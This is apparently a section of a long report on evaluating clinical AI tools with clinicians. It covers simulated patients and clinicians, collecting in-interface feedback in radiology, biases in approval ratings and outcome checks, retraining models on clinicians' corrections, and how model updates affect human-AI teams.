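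In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. However, the physicians worked alone, and the comparison left out the teams of specialists who would normally handle many of the complex cases. The 14-point gain from references shows how much a comparison with AI can depend on what the physicians are allowed to look up.

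MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis and another of whom objects to expensive tests. These simulated doctors are parts of the diagnostic system and do not represent its users. The 83% therefore measures the system working alone, and what a physician would do with its advice remains unknown. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. That study would replace the simulated patients with real ones, but it would not measure how well physicians and the system perform together either.

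### How well simulated patients predicted real people

The strongest evidence against using programs in place of people comes from a study of the general public. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about health problems at home, such as a sudden severe headache. The participants chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some could consult one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

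The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Finally, they repeated the experiment in 300 simulated conversations, with one language model playing the patient and consulting another.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

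People who used the models were no better at choosing an action than those who did not, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The transcripts show two reasons for the gap between the models and their users. First, many people left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Across all conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73%. Second, when a model did mention a relevant condition, people often left it out of their final answer.

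The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. Ten simulated patients chose an action for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and in 26 combinations either all ten were right or all ten were wrong. A developer who relied on them would have expected about 61% of users to name a relevant condition, but only about a third of real users did.

Simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher at choosing the right action. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the two groups' scores for naming conditions. These comparisons are less conclusive than they look, because each model had only ten scenarios and the margins of error were wide. The simulated scores also jumped between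 0% and 100%, so real scores would have varied less across scenarios even if both groups had struggled with the same ones.

#### How far this applies to clinicians

The participants were not clinicians, and a doctor would have known which symptoms to mention. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would benefit. A hospital choosing a tool for its doctors today should therefore not rely on the figures themselves.

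The second problem, failing to use a correct suggestion, does affect health workers. Those in the Nigerian clinics described earlier were barely better than chance at choosing which of a language model's recommendations to follow. A simulated clinician would have to reproduce that weakness, but a language model told to act as a doctor may well be too good at recognizing another model's correct answer.

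Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also fairly basic, because the researchers told a language model to play a patient but did not fit it to records of how people describe their symptoms. A fitted model might have left out more information and made more varied choices. VC-MedAI suggests that fitting can help, at least for predicting decisions similar to those in the data used for fitting.

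### What simulated clinicians are still good for

A program can test software without thinking like a clinician. SimClinician operates its dashboard in a real browser, using the same buttons as a psychologist, so it can find a button that stops working after an update, a decision missing from the log, or a page that slows down after thousands of uses. The 139 milliseconds are useful here for judging whether the system responds quickly enough. Finding such faults beforehand also keeps clinicians from spending an expensive session waiting for repairs.

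Simulation can also show which assumptions about clinicians most affect the result, though not whether those assumptions are accurate. In the earlier invented example, the team using Model A found 88.5% of cases. If clinicians caught 80% of the model's misses instead of 30%, the team would find 93.5%, a gain of 5 points. If they accepted 85% of its correct alerts instead of 95%, the team would find 79.5%, a loss of 9 points. Model A's developer should therefore carefully measure how often clinicians reject correct alerts, even if over-reliance seems the more obvious danger.

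Researchers can use the same approach to plan how many clinicians they need. Suppose they are comparing two designs and want an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of planted errors caught. They would need about 150 independent decisions per group. If each clinician judges four errors, they would need about 60 clinicians per group when the correlation between one clinician's decisions is 0.2, and about 94 when it is 0.5. A formula is enough for this example, but a simulation can also account for complications such as errors of different difficulty and clinicians who leave early.

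Using simulated clinicians to narrow down a long list of designs is riskier. A developer might run all 48 combinations through a program and test only the two highest-ranked ones with real clinicians. If the program simulates clinicians' behavior inaccurately, the developer could discard the best design and never find out. As a precaution, the developer can also test a low-ranked design with the clinicians. If they do as well with it as with the top two, the developer should not trust the program's ranking of the other 45.

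## Collecting clinicians' feedback in the interface where they read

Clinicians' time is usually the scarcest resource in a test, so the software should record as much as possible from each decision they make. Many hospitals collect opinions of an AI tool later, outside the interface where clinicians read. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The most common way to monitor a tool was manually comparing its past results with radiologists' reports. Users did not record AI errors consistently, because doing so added to their work. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a system that shows the AI's outlines of the liver and spleen in the PACS but collects radiologists' comments in a separate online form.

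A radiologist who fills in a feedback form at the end of the day has to remember which scan the model got wrong and where the error was. If they can instead correct the output on the image, the software can save the correction along with the case, position, model version and time. In a simulated test, it can also save the radiologist's initial answer.

IHE, which sets out how hospital systems should exchange data, has published a format for such records, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025). It is in trial use and covers evaluation before deployment as well as routine work. Each finding gets one of six statuses: accepted, modified, rejected, added (the AI missed it), unassessed, or unable to assess. The record also holds the reviewer's identity, the time and the AI software version. A corrected result replaces the original on ordinary screens, but the archive keeps both, so researchers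 can compare them.

The "unassessed" status distinguishes an outline that nobody has looked at from one that a radiologist has checked, which a system that stored only corrections could not do. Feedback is also less precise if the AI delivers its results as a screenshot or a PDF, because the radiologist can then only accept or reject the whole file, even if four of its five findings are right.

IHE also suggests calculating the share of correct results by dividing accepted findings by the total of accepted and modified findings. This leaves out rejected findings, so a model would score 100% if radiologists accepted 80 of its findings and rejected the other 100. A companion formula for incorrect results includes rejected and missed findings, and would give 125% in this example, so a hospital should not use the first formula by itself.

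### From a thumbs up to the patient's outcome

Forms of feedback differ in how much they tell a developer and how much work they take. Suppose a model has outlined a suspected tumor on a brain scan:

| Form of feedback | Example | What the developer learns | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | Someone was dissatisfied | One click |
| Reason code | "Wrong location" | The kind of fault | Another click or two |
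| Corrected label | "Blood vessel, not tumor" | What the clinician thinks is the right answer | A few seconds, plus the thinking |
| Edited outline | The radiologist redraws the edge | Where the model was wrong, and by how much | Possibly minutes on a 3D scan |
| Later outcome | A biopsy result | Whether the model and the clinician were right | No clicks, but staff must link records, perhaps months later |

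Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be hard to interpret. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model built into the health record at an academic medical center. Cardiology physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners in the same department rejected 1 of 40. Physicians who gave a reason complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. The nurse practitioners may have needed only an overview, or they may have overlooked similar faults, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

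Reason codes help, but researchers disagree about whether they can replace written comments. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, argue that feedback must have fixed fields to be useful, because developers can't recalibrate a model or check its fairness from free text. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a counterexample. A clinician wrote that an almost perfect note had attributed the psychiatric problems of a patient's father to the patient. The developers traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to speech software that distinguished speakers better. Complaints about such errors then became much rarer, although it is hard to say which change worked because both were made at once. A code such as "factual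 error" would not have pointed to the cause. A test should collect both kinds of feedback, because fixed fields are better for counting known faults and comments are better for discovering new ones.

An edited outline is more informative than agreement or disagreement, as Kadoury and colleagues point out, but it is still one reader's opinion. A biopsy is better evidence of the truth, though it may not show which part of the outline was wrong.

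Clinicians will not do much extra work for a developer's benefit. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, one radiologist said that a tool with too many clicks would go unused. *A Multisite, Report-Based, Centralized Infrastructure for Feedback and Monitoring of Radiology AI/ML* (Benjamin, Engelhard and colleagues, 2020) proposes collecting labels from work that radiologists already do. While dictating a report, the radiologist says "hyperlink" to connect a phrase such as "aneurysm" to its position on the image, and the software stores the pair as a label. The proposal comes from Philips, which would benefit from selling such a system. The labels cover only what the radiologist noticed and thought worth mentioning, which is the method's main weakness.

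### Three levels of connection to the hospital's systems

*Integrating AI into Radiology workflow* (Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues, 2019) described three levels at which a hospital can connect a model to its systems. Its example was a model that marks brain metastases, which are tumors that have spread to the brain.

At the research level, a radiologist sends a scan to the model by hand, and its marks go to a separate research archive. The radiologist has to open another viewer to see them. The patient's record stays the same, and doctors who have access only to the general image archive cannot see the results.

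At the production level, the hospital's software automatically sends the right images to the model and stores the model's marks in the main archive, where they become part of the patient's record. The hospital can also use the marks to move urgent scans up the queue. Radiologists see the marks in their usual software but have no tool for correcting them.

The feedback level adds a viewer where radiologists can add, change or delete marks, and a database that stores their edits. A training server periodically collects the new scans and corrected marks to update the model.

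These levels combine the choice of whether the output enters the patient's record with the separate choice of whether clinicians can correct it. A simulated test needs the correction tools but must keep its results out of the record. A hospital can do this by connecting the editing viewer to the separate research archive. *MAIA* (2025) describes a platform where radiologists test a model in a setting similar to clinical work and give feedback in the same place. Dikici and colleagues tested the feedback level only in a simulated deployment, by retraining their model on growing sets of stored scans.

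### One angiogram's path through PACS-AI

Kadoury and colleagues built PACS-AI, an open-source platform that now connects these steps in working hospitals. Six Canadian institutions have installed it. Its viewer is based on the same open-source program that Dikici's team used.

Consider a patient at the Montreal Heart Institute who may be having a heart attack. Doctors take a coronary angiogram, an X-ray video of the heart's arteries. They also want to know the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. Ultrasound normally measures it but is often unavailable during the procedure. A model called CathEF estimates it from the angiogram:

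1. PACS-AI checks the hospital archive for new studies, usually every 60 seconds, and copies the angiogram to a server inside the hospital.
2. Preset rules choose which models to run, based on the type of scan, the site, the care pathway and the patient's consent.
3. CathEF produces an estimate in about four seconds.
4. The estimate appears in the image viewer with a label that states the model's purpose and known weaknesses. An abnormal estimate also puts a flag on the worklist.
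5. The clinician reviews the result beside the video and rates it. A negative rating opens a fixed list of reasons.
6. The software logs the rating with the model's input, output and version, and the time.

If the clinician takes a low estimate seriously, the patient gets an ultrasound, which can later serve as the reference standard.

Kadoury and colleagues found that an unchanged model gave inconsistent results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library that runs it, because some versions processed the images differently. They now supply each model with ten benchmark exams so that a hospital can confirm the model reproduces the expected predictions.

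#### What the platform recorded

The figures from Montreal come from live use and silent trials, not a simulation. Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, the platform sent 413 angiogram studies to three models, creating 607 jobs. It completed 515 of them (84.8%). The other 92 all failed because the study contained no images of the type the model needed, so the software rejected it before the model ran. Clinicians had no results to rate for these jobs, so the hospital also needs the job log to find such failures.

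The ratings cover a different period, the 13 weeks to August 3, and every model at the institute. Clinicians rated 638 results, or 14.9% of the reports the models returned, and 498 of the ratings (78.1%) were positive. They gave these reasons for the 140 negative ones:

| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
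| Wrong series of images or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

At least 38 of the 140 complaints, those about wording and speed, are unrelated to whether the result was correct. A wrong series may come from the software that selected the images. But missed findings are probably more common than the table indicates, because a clinician who overlooks the same finding has no reason to complain.

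The 638 ratings covered 14.9% of the reports, so the models must have returned about 4,280 reports, of which about 3,640 got no rating. The true approval rate would be about 97% if clinicians would have approved all the unrated reports, and about 12% if they would have rejected them all. Neither extreme is plausible, but the ratings alone do not rule them out.

### Why approval is not accuracy

#### Clinicians choose what to rate

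A rate of 14.9% is high for voluntary feedback. In the study by Unell and colleagues, users rated 1.6% of 74,729 interactions. Residents used the tool often but seldom gave feedback, while registered nurses gave it much more readily. A program for predicting rejections had a 16% higher AUROC when it was given the user's role and department and the language model's name as well as the question. Ratings may therefore depend about as much on who gives them as on what the answer contains.

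A single user can account for much of the feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined physicians' comments on software that writes notes from recorded consultations. Physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%). Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any comment, and one left 151. Problems specific to sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety-related comments, apparently because a single sleep specialist wrote so many. Dai and colleagues also warn that a lack of comments does not imply satisfaction, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

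Voluntary feedback can also decline while people keep using a tool. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, tested an assistant with 28 physicians at a Brussels hospital for a month, then made it available to the whole hospital. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it, and more than half of the clinicians did so at least weekly, but they gave less feedback than the physicians in the pilot. A drop in complaints after launch may therefore mean only that people have stopped reporting problems.

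Here is an invented example of how clinicians' choice of what to rate distorts the figures. A model produces 1,000 results, and clinicians mostly rate the doubtful cases. Every rating is correct:

| | Clear cases | Doubtful cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct results | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 (88%) |
| Results that clinicians rate | 40 | 100 | 140 |
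| Rated results that they approve | 38 (95%) | 60 (60%) | 98 (70%) |

The model is right 88% of the time but gets 70% approval, because doubtful cases make up a fifth of its work and five-sevenths of the ratings. If the hospital knows which cases are doubtful, it can correct for this by weighting the approval rates for other cases (95%) and doubtful cases (60%) by their share of the model's work, which gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* describes software for a similar problem, in which researchers have deliberately checked a disproportionate number of positive cases.

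This correction assumes the rated cases are typical of their group. Suppose clinicians still rate 100 doubtful results but react more often to errors, rating 60 of the 80 wrong ones and 40 of the 120 right ones. Approval in that group falls to 40%, and the corrected total is 84%, which is still too low.

More generally, if every rating is correct,

odds of approval = odds that a result is correct × (share of correct results rated ÷ share of wrong results rated).

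In Montreal, clinicians gave 498 positive ratings and 140 negative ones, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. If we count every negative rating as an error and assume that wrong results were three times as likely to be rated as correct ones, the models were right about 91% of the time. If wrong results were only a third as likely to be rated, perhaps because busy clinicians ignored them, the models were right about 54% of the time.

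Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so agreement rates are not unbiased estimates of accuracy. The effect could be large. DeepRV, another of their models, is used to detect weakness of the right side of the heart, and its positive results are right 27.7% of the time and its negative results 95.8%. Clinicians who rated every result correctly would approve about 28% of the results if they rated only flagged patients, and about 96% if they rated only the others. The improvement in weekly approval at Montreal could therefore reflect better results or just a change in which results people rated.

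#### Clinicians can follow the model, or be wrong themselves

A clinician who sees the output before forming an opinion may approve it because of automation bias. Chow and colleagues found that comparison with radiologists' reports is common, but it has the same weakness if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report.

Even without that influence, a thumbs up may mean only that the clinician agrees with the model. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, radiologists who had used a tool that detects brain bleeds were much more willing to trust it when it agreed with their own reading. Clinicians would therefore rate a model highly even if it missed the same bleeds they did.

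A clinician's disagreement doesn't prove that the model made an error. In the randomized trial *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, an AI system triggered e-mails to physicians whose patients seemed likely to need a new cancer treatment soon. The physicians answered about 12% of the e-mails and disagreed with the AI in 44 of 254 responses. When the researchers reviewed those 44 cases, they found only one clear false positive. In 27, the scans showed mixed, uncertain or slow progression, so either side could reasonably have been right. In three more, the patient was too ill to start a new treatment. A developer who treated all 44 responses as model errors would have been correcting mostly defensible predictions.

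### Getting an estimate that can be trusted

#### Random review

The simplest remedy for selective rating is to have the software pick results at random and ask a clinician to assess each one. In Montreal, 200 randomly chosen results would have been enough to estimate the overall approval rate to within about 6 percentage points, with less than a third as many ratings as clinicians actually gave.

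Collecting feedback in the interface works only if clinicians assess nearly all the chosen results, so it helps to ask them directly. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers requested feedback on every completed analysis and received 96 submissions for 111 conversations, or 86.5%. One analysis could take several conversations, so the response rate per analysis may have been higher.

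A simulated test can do better because the organizers choose the cases and the software can require an assessment before it opens the next one. Some participants may click "accept" just to continue, but the organizers can detect this by planting errors. Random review is a poor way to find rare faults, because if 2% of results are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about four errors. Hospitals should therefore keep the voluntary button for discovering problems and use the random sample to estimate how common they are.

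#### Blind second reading

To remove the AI's influence, a second clinician can interpret the case without seeing the AI's output or the first clinician's answer. Benjamin and colleagues note that developers can collect experts' feedback with or without showing them the algorithm's output. A hospital could compare the blind reading with the model's result and the first clinician's rating, and ask a third person to settle any differences.

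Blind reading doubles the clinicians' work, so it makes sense to limit it to the random sample. The sample should include cases in which the first clinician approved the model's result, because reviewing only disagreements cannot find the errors that the clinician and the model both made. Two readers can also miss the same faint tumor, in which case only the patient's later course will show it.

#### Checks against outcomes

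Researchers checked CathEF's estimates against ultrasound scans taken within seven days in 207 patients at two Canadian heart centers. The AUROC was 0.84 for an ejection fraction of 50% or less and 0.90 for 40% or less. The model seemed to do worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later. The heart's function may have changed by then, which would make a correct estimate look wrong.

Outcome checks have a selection problem of their own, called verification bias, because doctors mostly order further tests for patients who seem ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 people who have a screening scan:

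| Scan result | People | Have a biopsy | Biopsy finds cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers (91% sensitivity) and was normal in 35 of the 60 people without cancer (58% specificity). But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. If the people who had biopsies were typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. Sensitivity is then only 57%, and specificity is 91%.

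The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers that biopsies found in people with normal scans. If the biopsies had found three, the corrected sensitivity would be 69%. Statistical correction is therefore unreliable when there are few missed cases, as one would expect with a good model.

Using a different test for people with normal results does not solve the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that checking positive results with a better reference test than negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Following up everyone is safer but less common than it should be. Only seven of the 13 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked women with negative screens to a cancer registry.

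In a simulated test, researchers can use past patients whose outcomes they already know, so they don't have to wait for results. But they should not choose only patients who had a biopsy. Most of those patients had something suspicious on their scans, so researchers would learn little from them about cancers that both doctors and the model missed.

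## Retraining on clinicians' corrections and how much time it saves

A developer can retrain a model on the corrections radiologists make to its outlines during a test, then give them a better version for the next round. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm did this with a model that outlines spinal metastases on CT scans. They describe the project in *MAIA*, their paper on the platform that connects the hospital's scans, the viewer and the training software.

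A batch of scans goes through these steps:

1. Hospital software searches patient records by diagnosis and picks out those with suitable scans. It can filter them by date, age, sex and technical details such as slice thickness.
2. The hospital's IT department checks the quality of the data and the ethical permits. The software then pseudonymizes the scans, which means replacing names and other identifying details with codes, and sends them to the project's own image archive.
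3. A radiologist opens a scan in an image viewer, where the model's outlines are already visible.
4. The radiologist approves or corrects the outlines, and the viewer sends them to the training server.
5. The developers retrain the model on the larger set of labeled scans and load the next batch.

The project started with 30 labeled cases, and the team repeated the cycle until it had 150. The model's sensitivity (the share of disease that it detected) rose from 55% to 82%.

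### What the Swedish figures leave open

Once the team had 150 cases, it also experimented extensively with the pipeline, the series of steps that turns a raw scan into a finished outline. The final version crops each scan around the spine and increases the contrast before passing it to the model. The researchers could have separated the effect of these changes from that of the extra labels by training the final pipeline on the original 30 cases and the original pipeline on all 150, but they report neither result.

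They also don't report specificity or the number of false alarms, which matters because a model can gain sensitivity just by outlining more things. They don't describe the test cases either. If the test had 50 metastases, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 82% would run from about 69% to 90%.

Both percentages measure how the models performed on their own. Radiologists corrected the outlines, but nobody tested whether they found more metastases with the later model than with the earlier one or without a model.

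The researchers write that testing and correcting a model in the same place speeds up evaluation and retraining. This is plausible, but they did not time any of the steps. They also planned to have each approved or corrected scan trigger retraining automatically, but had not yet built this.

The brain metastasis experiment by Dikici and colleagues is better evidence of what more labels can do, because they compared versions of their model at the same sensitivity. With 93 labeled exams, the model made 14.2 false marks per patient when it found 90% of the metastases. With 155 exams it made 9.78, and with 217 it made 9.12. The first 62 extra exams removed more than four false marks per patient, and the next 62 removed fewer than one. The comparison is imperfect because they tested each version on held-out parts of its own dataset, so the test exams changed as the dataset grew. Still, a developer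 who plots false marks against the number of labeled exams after each round can see when further corrections are no longer worth the radiologists' time.

### How active learning chooses the cases

The Stockholm team used MONAI Label, free software for labeling medical images with a model's help. *MONAI Label* (Diaz-Pinto, Alle and colleagues, 2022) explains how the software supports active learning, in which the model helps choose the cases that humans label next.

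The software ranks the unlabeled scans by how uncertain the model is about them and gives the clinician the most uncertain ones first. To estimate uncertainty, it can run the model several times on the same scan, either switching off different random parts of the network each time or altering the scan slightly, for example by rotating it. If the outlines differ a lot between runs, the model is uncertain. After the clinician has labeled these scans, the developer retrains the model and the software ranks the remaining scans again.

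The idea is that a clinician's correction teaches the model little if the outline was already right. But a model can be confidently wrong. If it misses a faint metastasis in every run, the runs agree and the scan goes to the bottom of the list. Developers can guard against this by adding some randomly chosen scans to each batch. They also need a random sample to measure accuracy, as they do with clinicians' ratings.

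### How much labeling time a model saves

Diaz-Pinto and colleagues timed the labeling of 36 CT scans of the spleen. In the first of four rounds, the user outlined 11 scans without help from a trained model. In later rounds, the user clicked on points inside or outside the spleen, and a model called DeepGrow drew the outline. After each round, the researchers retrained DeepGrow on all the scans labeled so far.

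| Round | Scans labeled | Labeling time | Time per scan | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 275 minutes | 25 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 2 | 5 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 135 minutes |
| 3 | 10 | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 250 minutes |
| 4 | 10 | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Total | 36 | 365 minutes | 10 minutes | 835 minutes |

By the fourth round, labeling a scan took 94% less time than in the first. The saving over the whole project was smaller because the first 11 scans were slow to label and took up three-quarters of the total labeling time.

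The time saved also depends heavily on which method DeepGrow is compared with. Painting all 36 spleens by hand would have taken 900 minutes, so DeepGrow saved 59%. Tracing contours with a better manual tool would have taken 450 minutes, which reduces the saving to 19%. A third tool fills in the organ from a few rough scribbles and needs no previously labeled scans. It would have taken 72 minutes, a fifth of the time the DeepGrow project needed.

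These figures are too weak to predict how much time another team would save. The manual totals are exact multiples of 25, 12.5 and 2 minutes per scan, which suggests that the researchers multiplied a typical time by the number of scans instead of timing every scan with every tool. The researchers also do not compare the quality of the labels each tool produced, and the user may have become faster with practice. The spleen is a single organ in a predictable place, whereas a radiologist looking for metastases has to search the whole spine and decide what each spot is.

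The experiment does not show how much time active learning saves either. DeepGrow needs a person's clicks before it can draw anything, so it cannot rank unlabeled scans. Another model in MONAI Label, DeepEdit, can produce a first outline without clicks, as the Stockholm workflow requires. For DeepEdit, the researchers measured how long an expert took to outline one heart chamber by hand, which was about 10 minutes, or 160 minutes for 16 scans. With DeepEdit, training could start after one or two scans instead of all 16. The researchers also report that neurosurgeons who outlined 220 brain lesions with MONAI Label's help saved 50% to 80% of their time, but they do not explain how the saving was measured.

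A simulated test could easily include a controlled measurement of the time saved. The software would randomly assign each radiologist some scans to label from a blank image and others to label starting from the model's outlines. Other experts would then grade all the labels without knowing which method the radiologist had used. Without this grading, a radiologist who approved every outline in ten seconds would appear to save a lot of time, even if the outlines were wrong.

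### Where the time goes in a retraining cycle

Labeling is only one part of the cycle. The developer also has to export the scans, return the labels to the training server, train the model, and verify that the new version is safe to use. Here is an invented example for a batch of 30 scans, in working days:

| Step | Separate programs | Shared interface | Shared interface and model outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
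| Export | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Labeling | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Return of labels | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 23 |
| Verification's share | 47% | 56% | 65% |

A shared interface shortens the export of scans and nearly eliminates the work of returning labels, since nobody has to convert files or match labels to scans. The export still takes some time because staff have to check permits and data quality. The labeling itself is faster because of the model's outlines, which a separate labeling program could also display.

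Neither improvement affects verification, which takes up a growing share of the cycle. Even if exporting, labeling and returning the scans took no time, the cycle would still last 16 days, so its speed could at most double. The spleen experiment shows a similar shift. Labeling took three times as long as training in the first round, but training took 24 times as long as labeling in the fourth. However, training can run overnight without a clinician, while verification often needs one.

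Testing a new version can take more of clinicians' time than retraining saves. Ten minutes saved on each of 30 scans adds up to five hours. If 20 clinicians then each read 60 cases to test the new version, at three minutes a case, they spend 60 hours.

Since verification takes about as long for a small update as for a large one, it makes sense to collect more corrections before each update. In the example, four updates of 30 cases each would need 60 days of verification, while one update of 120 cases would need 15. But clinicians would have to work with the older version for longer.

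Retraining after every corrected scan, as the Stockholm team plans, creates another problem in a simulated test because the first and last participants would use different models. Researchers could not tell whether differences in performance came from the model or from the participants' skill. They can avoid this by keeping the model fixed during each scored round and retraining it between rounds.

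### What can go wrong when a model learns from corrections

#### Labelers can follow the model's outlines

A radiologist who starts from the model's outlines may leave an imprecise edge alone or stop looking for other tumors once the marked ones seem right. In the mammography experiment described earlier, radiologists usually followed wrong suggestions. If labelers do the same, the model's next version learns the old version's mistakes as if they were correct.

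Such labels are even more harmful in a test set. Suppose the test scans contain 100 tumors and the model finds 80. If labelers start from its outlines and notice only five of the 20 tumors it missed, the reference standard will list 85 tumors. The model's measured sensitivity will then be 80 ÷ 85, or 94%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

As with feedback, the safeguard is to have clinicians outline scans without seeing the model's output. They should do this for all the test scans and a random sample of the training scans. The developer can then compare their outlines of the sample with the corrected ones to see how much the model influenced the labelers. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers planned updates to AI devices, recommends describing how many clinicians set the reference standard, their qualifications,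 what data they had and how they settled disagreements. It also recommends that manufacturers consider whether errors in the reference standard tend to coincide with the device's own errors, as they would if clinicians made the reference standard by correcting the model's outlines.

#### The model can adopt a few clinicians' habits

If two radiologists supply most of the corrections, the model may learn to outline tumors as generously as they do, or to ignore the small spots they consider harmless. It will then seem to improve when the same two radiologists judge it, even if others disagree.

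Developers can prevent this by recruiting labelers from several hospitals and giving some scans to more than one labeler to measure how much their labels differ. Clinicians who did not supply the corrections should label the test set. The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data. A hospital that deliberately adapts a model to its own patients should test that version on them and not assume that it works elsewhere.

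#### Retraining can erase earlier skills

Corrections come mostly from cases the model got wrong. If a developer continues training on those cases alone, the model may get better at unusual metastases but worse at ordinary ones, a decline called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old cases with the new ones makes forgetting less likely, and testing every new version on the old types of cases can reveal it.

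The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing with the original catches small losses that can add up over several updates. If each update may lose up to two points of sensitivity relative to the previous version, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and pass, leaving the model's sensitivity 7.5 points below the original's.

#### Repeated testing makes the test too easy

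Developers who keep reusing the same test cases gradually choose versions that suit those cases. Suppose 20 versions all have a true sensitivity of 80%, and the developer tests each on 100 tumors. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so some versions will do better than others by luck. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. Versions of one model usually make many of the same errors, which shrinks the effect, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

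The solution is a locked test set:

1. Before active learning begins, the organizers choose test patients at random.
2. They keep all of a patient's scans on the same side of the split. The 217 exams in the study by Dikici and colleagues came from only 158 patients. If one scan of a patient were in the training set and a later one in the test set, the model might recognize a tumor it had already learned.
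3. They store the test scans and labels where the developers cannot open them.
4. The developers use other cases, called tuning data, to choose between versions, and submit only the chosen version for the locked test.
5. The organizers limit how much detail they report back and regularly add new patients, since even a locked set becomes less reliable with repeated use.

The new patients also keep the test up to date as scanners and treatments change. The organizers should still keep some of the original cases, or they won't be able to tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or harder patients.

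### How a more accurate update can make the team worse

Clinicians who use a model for months learn where it tends to fail. An update can make that knowledge wrong.

In this invented example, the old model is reliable in the upper spine but not in the lower spine. Radiologists have learned to check the lower spine carefully, and they catch 80% of the model's misses there but only 20% in the upper spine. We assume they accept every correct mark.

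| | Upper spine (100 tumors) | Lower spine (100 tumors) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model finds | 95 | 60 | 155 (77.5%) |
| Team with old model finds | 96 | 92 | 188 (94%) |
| New model finds | 80 | 90 | 170 (85%) |
| Team with new model finds | 84 | 98 | 182 (91%) |

The new model finds 15 more tumors, but the team finds six fewer, because many of the model's new misses are in places where the radiologists have stopped looking carefully. If the radiologists learned to check both areas carefully, the team would find 194 tumors.

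Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People in their experiment learned from experience when to trust an AI's recommendations. An update that made the AI more accurate could then reduce the human-AI team's performance if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the AI. The participants were not clinicians, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a hospital.

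The researchers proposed measuring the compatibility of an update:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

In the spine example, the old model found 95 tumors in the upper spine and 60 in the lower spine. The new model can find at most 80 of those 95 and all 60 of the others, so its compatibility is at most 140 ÷ 155, or 90%. It would be 100% if the update had only removed errors.

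Developers can also train for compatibility. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which measures the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors:

total loss = loss on all cases + *λ* × loss on the cases that the old version got right.

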